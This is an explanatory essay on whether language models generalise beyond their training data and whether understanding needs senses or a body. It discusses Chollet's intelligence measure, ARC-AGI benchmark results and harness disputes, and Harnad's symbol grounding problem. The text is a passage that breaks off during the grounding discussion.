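# Generality and embodiment as limits on language models, and whether humanoid robots will overcome them

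## The two supposed limits and the terms of the debate

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models are the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write working software and solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science, but researchers disagree about whether the same approach can lead to a machine as broadly capable as a person.

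Critics have two main doubts about language models. The first, about generalisation, is that the models may do well only on cases that resemble their training data. The second, about grounding, is that the models handle words without any contact with the things the words stand for. Many critics who worry about grounding conclude that a capable machine needs senses and a body, which is how robots, especially humanoid ones, came into the debate.

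### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Training means adjusting the weights. Developers begin with an immense collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the process, the network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and shifts the weights so that the right token becomes slightly more probable in that context. The quantity that training drives down is

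$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually followed. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answers.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, so the finished network holds much information about how people use "coconut" alongside "palm" and "milk". The dispute over grounding is about whether that amounts to knowing anything about coconuts.

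Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and its weights shift towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as an improvement because it needs no human feedback. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained an early version of its R1 model this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards came from simple rules, which checked whether the answer matched the known one, whether the code ran and whether the format was right. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that habits such as checking an answer seemed to emerge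 during the training. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted.

The reinforcement learning stage of training complicates the common picture of a language model as a machine that only imitates what people wrote. The model learns by trial and error, and its attempts have consequences, although they happen inside a computer and the method only works where something can check the result. Automatic checking is much easier for mathematics and code than for a folded shirt.

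### What a multimodal model adds, and what a robot needs

A multimodal model takes in images, and sometimes video or sound, as well as text. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the image into vectors, an interface maps these to the kind of vectors the language model already uses, and the language model processes the result. One way to link images to text is to train on captioned pictures, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog on a lawn" get similar vectors.

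Nearly everyone still calls general-purpose models "language models", even those that process more than text. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) uses the term for the systems behind Claude while noting that they now work with more than language. This usage causes confusion, because an argument about systems that have only ever processed text may not apply to models such as GPT-6 Astra, which also take in pictures.

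What a robot needs is a policy: a program, these days usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into its next movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) writes the policy as a probability distribution, which in simplified form is

$$\pi(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation (camera images and the robot's reading of its own joints), $l$ is an optional instruction in words, and the $a$'s are the next $k$ actions. Some robots also observe depth or touch. Each action is a list of numbers. In *GeoAware-VLA* (2025), seven numbers specify how to move and turn the gripper relative to where it is and how far to open it. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes another common format, in which the policy outputs changes in joint angles.

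Most such policies learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, often by teleoperation (steering the robot from a distance), and training makes the policy more likely to produce the recorded action given what the robot observed at that moment. This is mathematically close to next-token prediction, with movements in place of words. But people have been putting text on the internet for decades, and there is no comparable store of robot movements. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, observes that robots do not yet benefit from the kind of scaling that made language models powerful, and that robot data is expensive.

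Developers can connect a language model to a robot in two ways. They can train a multimodal model further on robot recordings until it outputs movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. Or they can leave the model unchanged and give it the robot as a tool, as they might give it a calculator or a web browser. A software loop called a harness then carries camera images to the model and motion commands to the robot. This is direct control when the model chooses each motion target itself, with no learned robot policy in between. An attempt is zero-shot if the model has had no examples of the task and no further training for it.

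### Two faults that need not go together

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those seen in training. It is narrow when the new cases differ only in detail (the same mug on a different table) and broad when they differ in kind. Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for, through perception, action or some other causal connection. A system could have either one without the other.

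Kadambi and colleagues describe a test that illustrates narrow generalisation. A point-light display shows a human figure as a few dots, and people recognise it effortlessly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at this than its predecessor, but even small rotations of the display could still make it fail. Shown a slightly rotated display, a model answered that the picture appeared to be a constellation. The model had the image and had learned from a great many pictures of people, but it failed to generalise from an upright figure to a tilted one. Kadambi and colleagues classify the error as a grounding problem, which suggests how easily the two faults are confused, but a camera would not have helped. They also expected better training to fix such errors, so the example illustrates a type of fault but is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

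The clearest case of missing grounding is imaginary. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses. It might start with one plus one and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If it could receive text, it could also learn history and physics from testimony. Nothing in the description limits the range of new problems it can reason about, but it would still never fully master the concept "red".

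Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding", two of which matter most here. Referential grounding connects a word to the thing it refers to, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds and movements that the system can represent. Chalmers's thinker lacks sensorimotor grounding, but it could still refer to Obama by using the name as other people do, because their use of it traces back to him. Anyone who says that language models are "ungrounded" should therefore specify which kind of grounding is missing.

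### Three claims about embodiment

The word "embodiment" also has several meanings. In robotics, it can mean having a body with sensors and motors through which a system acts and registers the results, or it can mean the particular robot body that a model controls. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, also count simulated bodies, as long as the system acts on its surroundings and receives feedback from them. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Kadambi and colleagues also include sensing and regulating internal states such as hunger and temperature, which robots with excellent hands may be unable to do at all.

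People who say that language models suffer from having no body may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that a model without a body does not mean anything by its words. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote, in a line that Chalmers quotes, that such models' knowledge "begins and ends with more words". No test score can settle this, since a sceptic can accept that an answer is right and still deny that the model meant anything by it.

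Another claim is that a model without a body will fail at tasks that require it to move things. This is a forecast, and it can go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, listed useful robotics, such as household work, among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. In September 2026, Isola wrote that the supposed obstacles to language models controlling robots were starting to disappear, though he added that dedicated robot systems still performed far better.

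The last claim is that no system can become generally intelligent without a body, even at work done entirely on a screen. This is the boldest of the three claims and the hardest to test.

Evidence about one of these claims may not affect the others. If a general-purpose model empties a dishwasher with a robot arm, that counts against the forecast of physical failure but does not show whether the model means anything by "plate". A model that broke every plate would not refute Ma and Narayanan, who allow that physical intuition may require a body but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition.

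Part of the disagreement over general ability is about what "general" should include, and no experiment will resolve that part. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties (motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience), none of which involves handling objects. Fellous and colleagues prefer a broader description, adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, which a program on a server fails to meet almost by definition.

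### What robots might contribute

Robots could matter in three ways, and the case for each is different.

Robots could be a source of training data. A robot that pushes a cup and records its fall obtains data about cause and effect that may be missing from anything people have written or filmed. Fellous and colleagues expect such experience to give an agent an interactive understanding of its surroundings. If they are right, building robots is a way to improve AI.

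Robots could be used to test what a model understands. Someone who doubts that a model understands weight or balance can have it control a robotic arm, which is harder to do without understanding than passing a written exam. Kadambi and colleagues see embodied models as a testbed of this kind for neuroscientists. The model need not learn anything from the robot in such a test. If a model that learned from text and images passes, that is evidence that it did not need a body to learn.

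Robots could also simply do physical work. Stacking shelves is worth money even if the robot doesn't understand shelves and its recordings never improve another model. Useful robots could therefore become widespread without contributing anything to general intelligence. Most of the commercial case for buying a humanoid is the work it would do, whereas the hope that humanoids will fix the faults of language models depends on the data they would supply.

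"Humanoid" describes a robot's body shape, roughly a torso with two arms, a head and usually two legs, rather than its intelligence. A humanoid may run a fixed routine or move only when a person teleoperates it, and even the most capable model may be controlling a single arm bolted to a bench. Isola points out that a model running in a data centre is not specially tuned to any one kind of robot, so it might control a car as easily as a factory arm. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues, on philosophical grounds, that understanding human intelligence requires attention to the human body, but that the general notion of intelligence should not depend on one particular embodiment.

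### Who holds which view

François Chollet, one of the critics of narrow generalisation, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he considers skill at familiar tasks poor evidence of it. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in his essay *Language Is Not All You Need*, wants to combine language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of how people think.

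LeCun regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In a lecture at Brown University, he called instead for world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what an action will do (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and treats the limits and metabolic demands of a physical body as part of what intelligence is. Kadambi and colleagues want future models to regulate internal states as well as act in an outside world.

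On the other side, Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, hold that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world. Chalmers takes no position on whether today's models think, and argues only that a lack of senses would not stop them from thinking. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence needs grounding, which an agent could get by acting in a digital environment. Isola thinks general-purpose models could soon be competent at using many kinds of robots. Slow responses and doubtful reliability are obstacles, but he suspects engineers can overcome them.

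## Do language models generalise to new problems?

A person who plays chess well can usually pick up other games quickly, because learning chess takes a general ability to learn, but a chess program may be unbeatable and still unable to play draughts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) used this difference to criticise most AI research. He argued that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by programming in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data, so a high score is poor evidence of how the system would cope with something its developers never planned for. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

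The objection is serious for language models because their training data covers so much that few exam questions are entirely new to them. If a model passes a law exam after training on every published law exam, its score may reflect only how much material it was trained on.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's definition uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ given $s_2$ as input. A program is also a string, so the same measure can express how much of a solution a system already has.

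Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and $I_0$ the system before it has practised. The system's priors are the share of the solution it starts with:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Its experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, added up over the steps:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid I_t) - H(S \mid I_t, d_t) \big]$$

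where $I_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives there. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if all one has is the initial system and $R$, the shortest program that would have done best on the practice cases:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, I_0)}{H(S)}$$

If the simplest behaviour that worked in practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task involves no generalisation. Intelligence is then

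$$\underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks $T$ that count, $\theta_T$ is the skill required at each, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on having that skill. The sum runs over the courses of practice $C$ that bring the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. By this measure, a system is more intelligent the further it can go beyond what it practised, and the less knowledge and practice it needs to do so.

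Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems, A and B, finish with the same passing score. Each starts with 100 bits of relevant knowledge, so $P = 0.1$. A needs 200 bits of new information from practice ($E = 0.2$) and B needs 800 ($E = 0.8$). Suppose also that the task's value, the required skill and the probability of passing are all 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. A then gets $0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2$ and B gets $0.6/(0.1 + 0.8) \approx 0.67$. Although their passing scores are the same, A is three times as intelligent at this task on Chollet's measure. The real gap would probably be wider, because B's longer practice would have covered more of the test and left less to generalise. If that lowered B's difficulty to 0.2, B would get only about 0.22. A system whose developers had built in 900 of the 1,000 bits would get at most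 $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, because at most a tenth of the solution would be left for it to find.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet offered the formula as a guide to designing tests and said that other definitions could be just as valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people mean by the word.

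In the formula, only *relevant* knowledge counts as a prior. Pre-training gives a language model an enormous amount of information, but knowing tax law hardly counts against it when the task is a maze. The size of the training data therefore does not settle the argument by itself, since it matters how much of that data is relevant to the test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a related criticism. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described a small neural network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even. Given an odd number, it got the last digit wrong, because no training example had ended in 1. Marcus worries that much larger networks are also reliable only on problems close to their training data, and that users cannot tell which problems those are. A good average score partly answers Chollet, but it is a weaker answer to Marcus, who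 is concerned about the failures that an average hides.

### From static puzzles to unfamiliar games

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions people seem to be born with about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry, so wide reading doesn't help a solver.

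In an easy puzzle of this kind, green lines on a black background form closed loops and open squiggles. In every "after" grid, the inside of each closed loop turns yellow and the rest stays the same. Most people see the rule within seconds, although nobody has told them that being inside something matters. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help.

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the Foundation, which now runs the tests. Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly even as they grew larger, and still did in March 2026. Scores rose only when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. On this evidence, Chollet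 was right about the language models of his day, and more pre-training alone did not fix the fault he had identified.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

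ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. Players are told to win but not what counts as winning. In one game, ls20, the screen is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and the player has a few keys. Pressing a key moves a block, which suggests that the block is the player. Some regions stop the block, so they must be walls. Moving onto a switch changes a small icon on the far side of the screen. The player has to notice the change, connect it to the switch and work out how the icon relates to finishing the level. The player has three lives. People who clear the first level typically take about ten moves, while random key presses clear it once in 355 tries.

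The Foundation set up its own studio to make the games and checked that they differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical version of Chollet's complexity idea. Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation made the other 110 harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

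The games favour people in one respect, because every version of ARC is meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition. First scores on such a test will make AI look worse than scores on a random sample of new problems would.

### How the games are scored against people

Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the Foundation ranked the players who finished it by the number of actions they took, and took the upper-median player (third out of four or five) as the human baseline $h$. An AI that takes $a$ actions gets

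$$\min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for that level. (The Foundation's printed formula squares the cap as well, but its explanation puts the maximum at 115%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes. Later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, level 1 is worth one fifteenth of the total and level 5 is worth five fifteenths.

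Take a five-level game in which the baseline is ten actions throughout. A model finishes level 1 in ten actions, levels 2 and 3 in twenty each, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1(1) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.25)}{15} = 15\%$$

although it finished 60% of the levels. The Foundation also stops a model that uses five times the human median number of actions. Finishing every level right at that limit would earn about 4%, so a score below 1% means that a model seldom got past the first levels.

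When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but a test that ordinary people find only fairly easy sets a different standard from one on which everyone does very well.

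### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten human players. The Foundation later switched to the upper median, which is less demanding, and Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% in its April paper.

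For a while the newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 7.8%, which Alberto called both scandalously bad and scandalously good in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions, and 99.9% when it could manage its memory as OpenAI had designed. Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for the semi-private set, 55 games that model developers have not seen but that commercial models play through an external connection.

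In the run with its own memory system at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected even an AI that solved the games to need more exploration than a person, and had expected that gap to last. The result is better evidence than a high score alone because critics had predicted otherwise in advance and then withdrew the prediction, which concerned the quantity at the centre of Chollet's definition.

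### The dispute over the two harnesses

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. It discards the private reasoning a model does before each move, so the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. In July, OpenAI also found that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

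The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When a game runs long, it summarises the history instead of cutting off the beginning, a method called compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. Turning them on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results both with and without these settings.

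ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting hardly matters with the adapter, but without it Astra does worse on low effort than on none. This drop is odd, but consistent with Marcus's view.

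Both sides cite this result because each harness supports a different claim. OpenAI's launch table sets Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the settings. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW objected that these scores come from different tests, and conceded that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Sceptics can add that people need no adapter, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn whatever a person can, as efficiently) should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

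For the question of generalisation, though, the adapter score is more informative. A person playing ls20 remembers what she was thinking a move ago, but a model on the Standard harness loses its earlier reasoning and has to rely on notes it wrote for itself. Doing badly under that handicap is a weakness in note-taking, which may matter for other work, but it is not a failure to learn new games. The adapter also contains no hints about how the games work.

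That last point separates Astra's adapter from the harnesses that ARC Prize was right to distrust. Before the release, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the researchers' strategies carried over to only some games. Astra's adapter score covers 55 private games, so a few that happened to suit the adapter cannot explain it.

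### Did developers train on similar puzzles?

Developers could have achieved these scores with extra training data, as Chollet described. A company can have a model invent thousands of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that gave correct ones. In Chollet's formula, this raises the system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

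The Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material. It does not show how much of the score depended on that material, but it makes 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 a shaky basis for claims about new problems.

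ARC-AGI-3 is harder to game in this way, because the private games have little in common with the public ones and each introduces several mechanics of its own. To show that high scores on the public games mean little, the Foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. A developer could still train a model on a huge number of invented games with the same grid and keys. The Foundation says it discounts such targeting "to the extent possible", but an outside tester cannot inspect a company's training data. OpenAI says the two harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover Astra's training data.

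Even if Astra trained on thousands of similar games, it still had to work out the rules of each private game by playing it, and it did so in fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded. It would have learned from the similar games how to explore an unfamiliar one, which is a broader skill than remembering solutions but narrower than the ability to take on any new problem.

ARC Prize's account of how Astra plays fits this reading. The model invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on screen, which a model that had merely memorised similar games would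 have little reason to do.

Success in a different format would be more persuasive. According to OpenAI, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. One demonstration is weak evidence, though, and the first Slay the Spire had been out for years, so the model may have learned about a similar game in training.

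### Seeing the grid

Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. The harness gives the model each screen as text, with thousands of numbers that stand for colours, and a maze is hard to recognise in that form. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3 and planning a minor one.

Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. Given the screen as raw numbers, the model took 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. With a picture of the same screen it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a written breakdown of the scene and the ability to run code it needed six. The differences are large, but Banwait ran the comparison only once, on one level.

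His agent, Sarbloh, uses ordinary code to pick out objects, enclosures and symmetries before a freely downloadable language model decides what to do. In November 2026 it scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, running on a single graphics card with a nine-hour limit and no internet connection. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21. The gain is large for a small system, but the two agents used different language models, so better perception may not account for all of it. Banwait's results on the public games also weaken his thesis. Without the perceptual briefing, the agent still cleared 143 of 183 levels, and adding the briefing raised its efficiency only from 59.4% to 63.5%.

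The Foundation takes the opposite view, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% on a game through the ordinary text interface once somebody supplied a strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise to 38.3% also supports this view, since OpenAI changed what the model remembered but left the screens as text. Perception was probably a real handicap for weaker models but a minor one for the best. Banwait's system would not count as a general learner in any case, because he designed its perception engine for these games, and Chollet would want to discount Banwait's own understanding of grids.

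### What remains weak

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not call it AGI. The games are small, their rules never vary and each has a definite way to win. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The games leave out at least three human abilities that bear on this disagreement.

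Astra learned the ARC games from little experience, but they are made up of objects, walls, switches and pursuers, which appear in a great deal of text and code, so its success may not show that it can learn an unfamiliar subject from a few examples. In March the Foundation argued that reasoning models do well where they already have broad knowledge of a field and where something can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not tied to prior knowledge in this way. People reason poorly about fields they know nothing of, so the contrast is exaggerated, but the Foundation's description of where models are strongest still holds. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, which covers genetics. Low scores on hard tests can have many causes, but these do show that a model can master every ARC game without mastering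 everything else.

Models also do not keep what they learn. Playing games does not change a deployed model's weights, so everything Astra discovers about a game is stored in its notes and conversation history. The harness keeps the notes for only one game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore cannot show whether playing fifty games would make a model better at the fifty-first, as it would a person. Chollet's formula does not measure this either, because it assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task afresh. OpenAI has made the notes last longer in Codex, its programming tool, where Astra can search records of earlier work on a project. This is useful, but it is closer to consulting notes than to becoming more skilled.

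The answers to open research questions cannot be in any training data, and recent evidence from such questions counts against the objection. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped bring it down to 186. OpenAI also credits Astra with improving a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Models could not have recalled new theorems, so the prime results refute the claim that language models only recombine known answers. But mathematics has an immense written record and proofs that others can check, so it is the sort of field where the Foundation expected models to succeed. The results are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that models depend on fields rich in data and easy to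 check.

The efficiency comparison also changes if it counts money or energy instead of moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity equivalent of a brain's effort would cost a fraction of a cent. Chollet left room for energy and computing time in his definition but chose to concentrate on information. People no longer lead in how efficiently they use information within a game, but they still use far less energy.

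### What would change the picture

Another high score on ARC-AGI-3 would now add little evidence. A stronger test would use problems designed after a model's training had finished, in a format unlike the ARC grids. The model would have to work out the goals, with its normal memory switched on. If leading models matched first-time human players on several such tests in a row, it would be hard to maintain that they generalise only narrowly. If scores instead fell to single digits each time the format changed, then recovered a few months later once developers had practice material, that would support Chollet's view. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly followed this pattern, although they recovered in only six months, including on games that developers could not see. Controlling an unfamiliar robot without any robot training would be another change of format.

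A company could also settle much of the argument over whether models rely on training with similar puzzles. It could train two versions of a model, one with ARC-like games in its data and one without, and let outsiders test both. If the version without them still learned the private games about as fast as people do, training on similar games could not explain its skill.

To test Marcus's complaint, researchers would instead take problems that a model solves, change each in many small ways that a person would barely notice, and report the worst result along with the average.

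## The argument that understanding needs senses and a body

Another group of critics holds that a model could pass every test of new problems and still not understand a word it produced. Earlier versions of this view appear in Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and in Hume, who traced all simple ideas back to sense impressions. In Chalmers's summary of the modern version, language models have no senses and genuine thought requires senses, so language models have no genuine thought.

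Some critics who draw this conclusion mean that a model's words are not about anything, which no test score can settle. Others predict that the model will make mistakes a person would not, and experiments can check for these.

### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, many AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. Such a program could go from "Dobbin is a horse" and "all horses are animals" to "Dobbin is an animal", and it would have worked just as well if the programmer had replaced each word with a different squiggle. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols could mean something to the system itself, not only to the people reading its output.

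He began with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. With good enough rules, his replies would pass for a native speaker's, but he would understand none of them. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either.

Harnad's own example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone using it to learn Chinese as a second language would look up an unknown word, find more unknown words, and have to look those up too. This is hard but perhaps possible, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way. He added in a footnote that it would not help to have all of Chinese literature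 to learn from, much as a language model has in pre-training.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A purely symbolic system has access only to symbols, which it handles by their shape.
2. Relating a symbol to other symbols gives it no meaning unless some of those already have meaning.
3. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

Harnad's remedy was to tie some symbols to perception. A child sees many horses, learns which visible features separate them from mules and donkeys, and applies the name "horse" to whatever has those features. The child learns "stripes" in the same way. A child who then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise one at first sight. Even in Harnad's view, only a basic stock of words must be learned through the senses, and other words can be grounded through definitions. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he calls these two routes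 direct and indirect grounding.

Harnad's target was rule-based programs, and he proposed neural networks as the part of the system that would learn the features of horses. But a network trained only on text gets no sensory input from horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for language models, which relate vectors to one another as older programs related symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents Harnad's objection as valid, on the grounds that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

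Later research weakened part of the dictionary example. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work that aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without prior information about which words matched. So a machine can do something like the task Harnad called difficult without the codebreaker's experience of the world. The work does not undermine his claim that the other version is impossible, because matching Chinese words to English ones does not establish what the words in either language are about.

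Harnad's argument is mainly about meaning. He conceded that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that engineers would have no reason to demand more if their ungrounded programs did everything they wanted. But he also expected such programs to fail. A program of the time might describe a scene sensibly but turn out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought programmers would never finish patching such gaps. This forecast has held up badly for questions asked in text. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière credited language models with answering commonsense questions and with near-human performance on many linguistic tasks. Harnad's own standard, the "Total Turing Test", is stricter because it requires a machine to recognise and handle objects as well as a person does, in addition to talking about them.

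### Do the senses connect words to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's remedy fails even for a machine that can see. Tying the word "horse" to a visual representation of horses connects two things inside the system, but it does not explain what makes the visual representation about horses.

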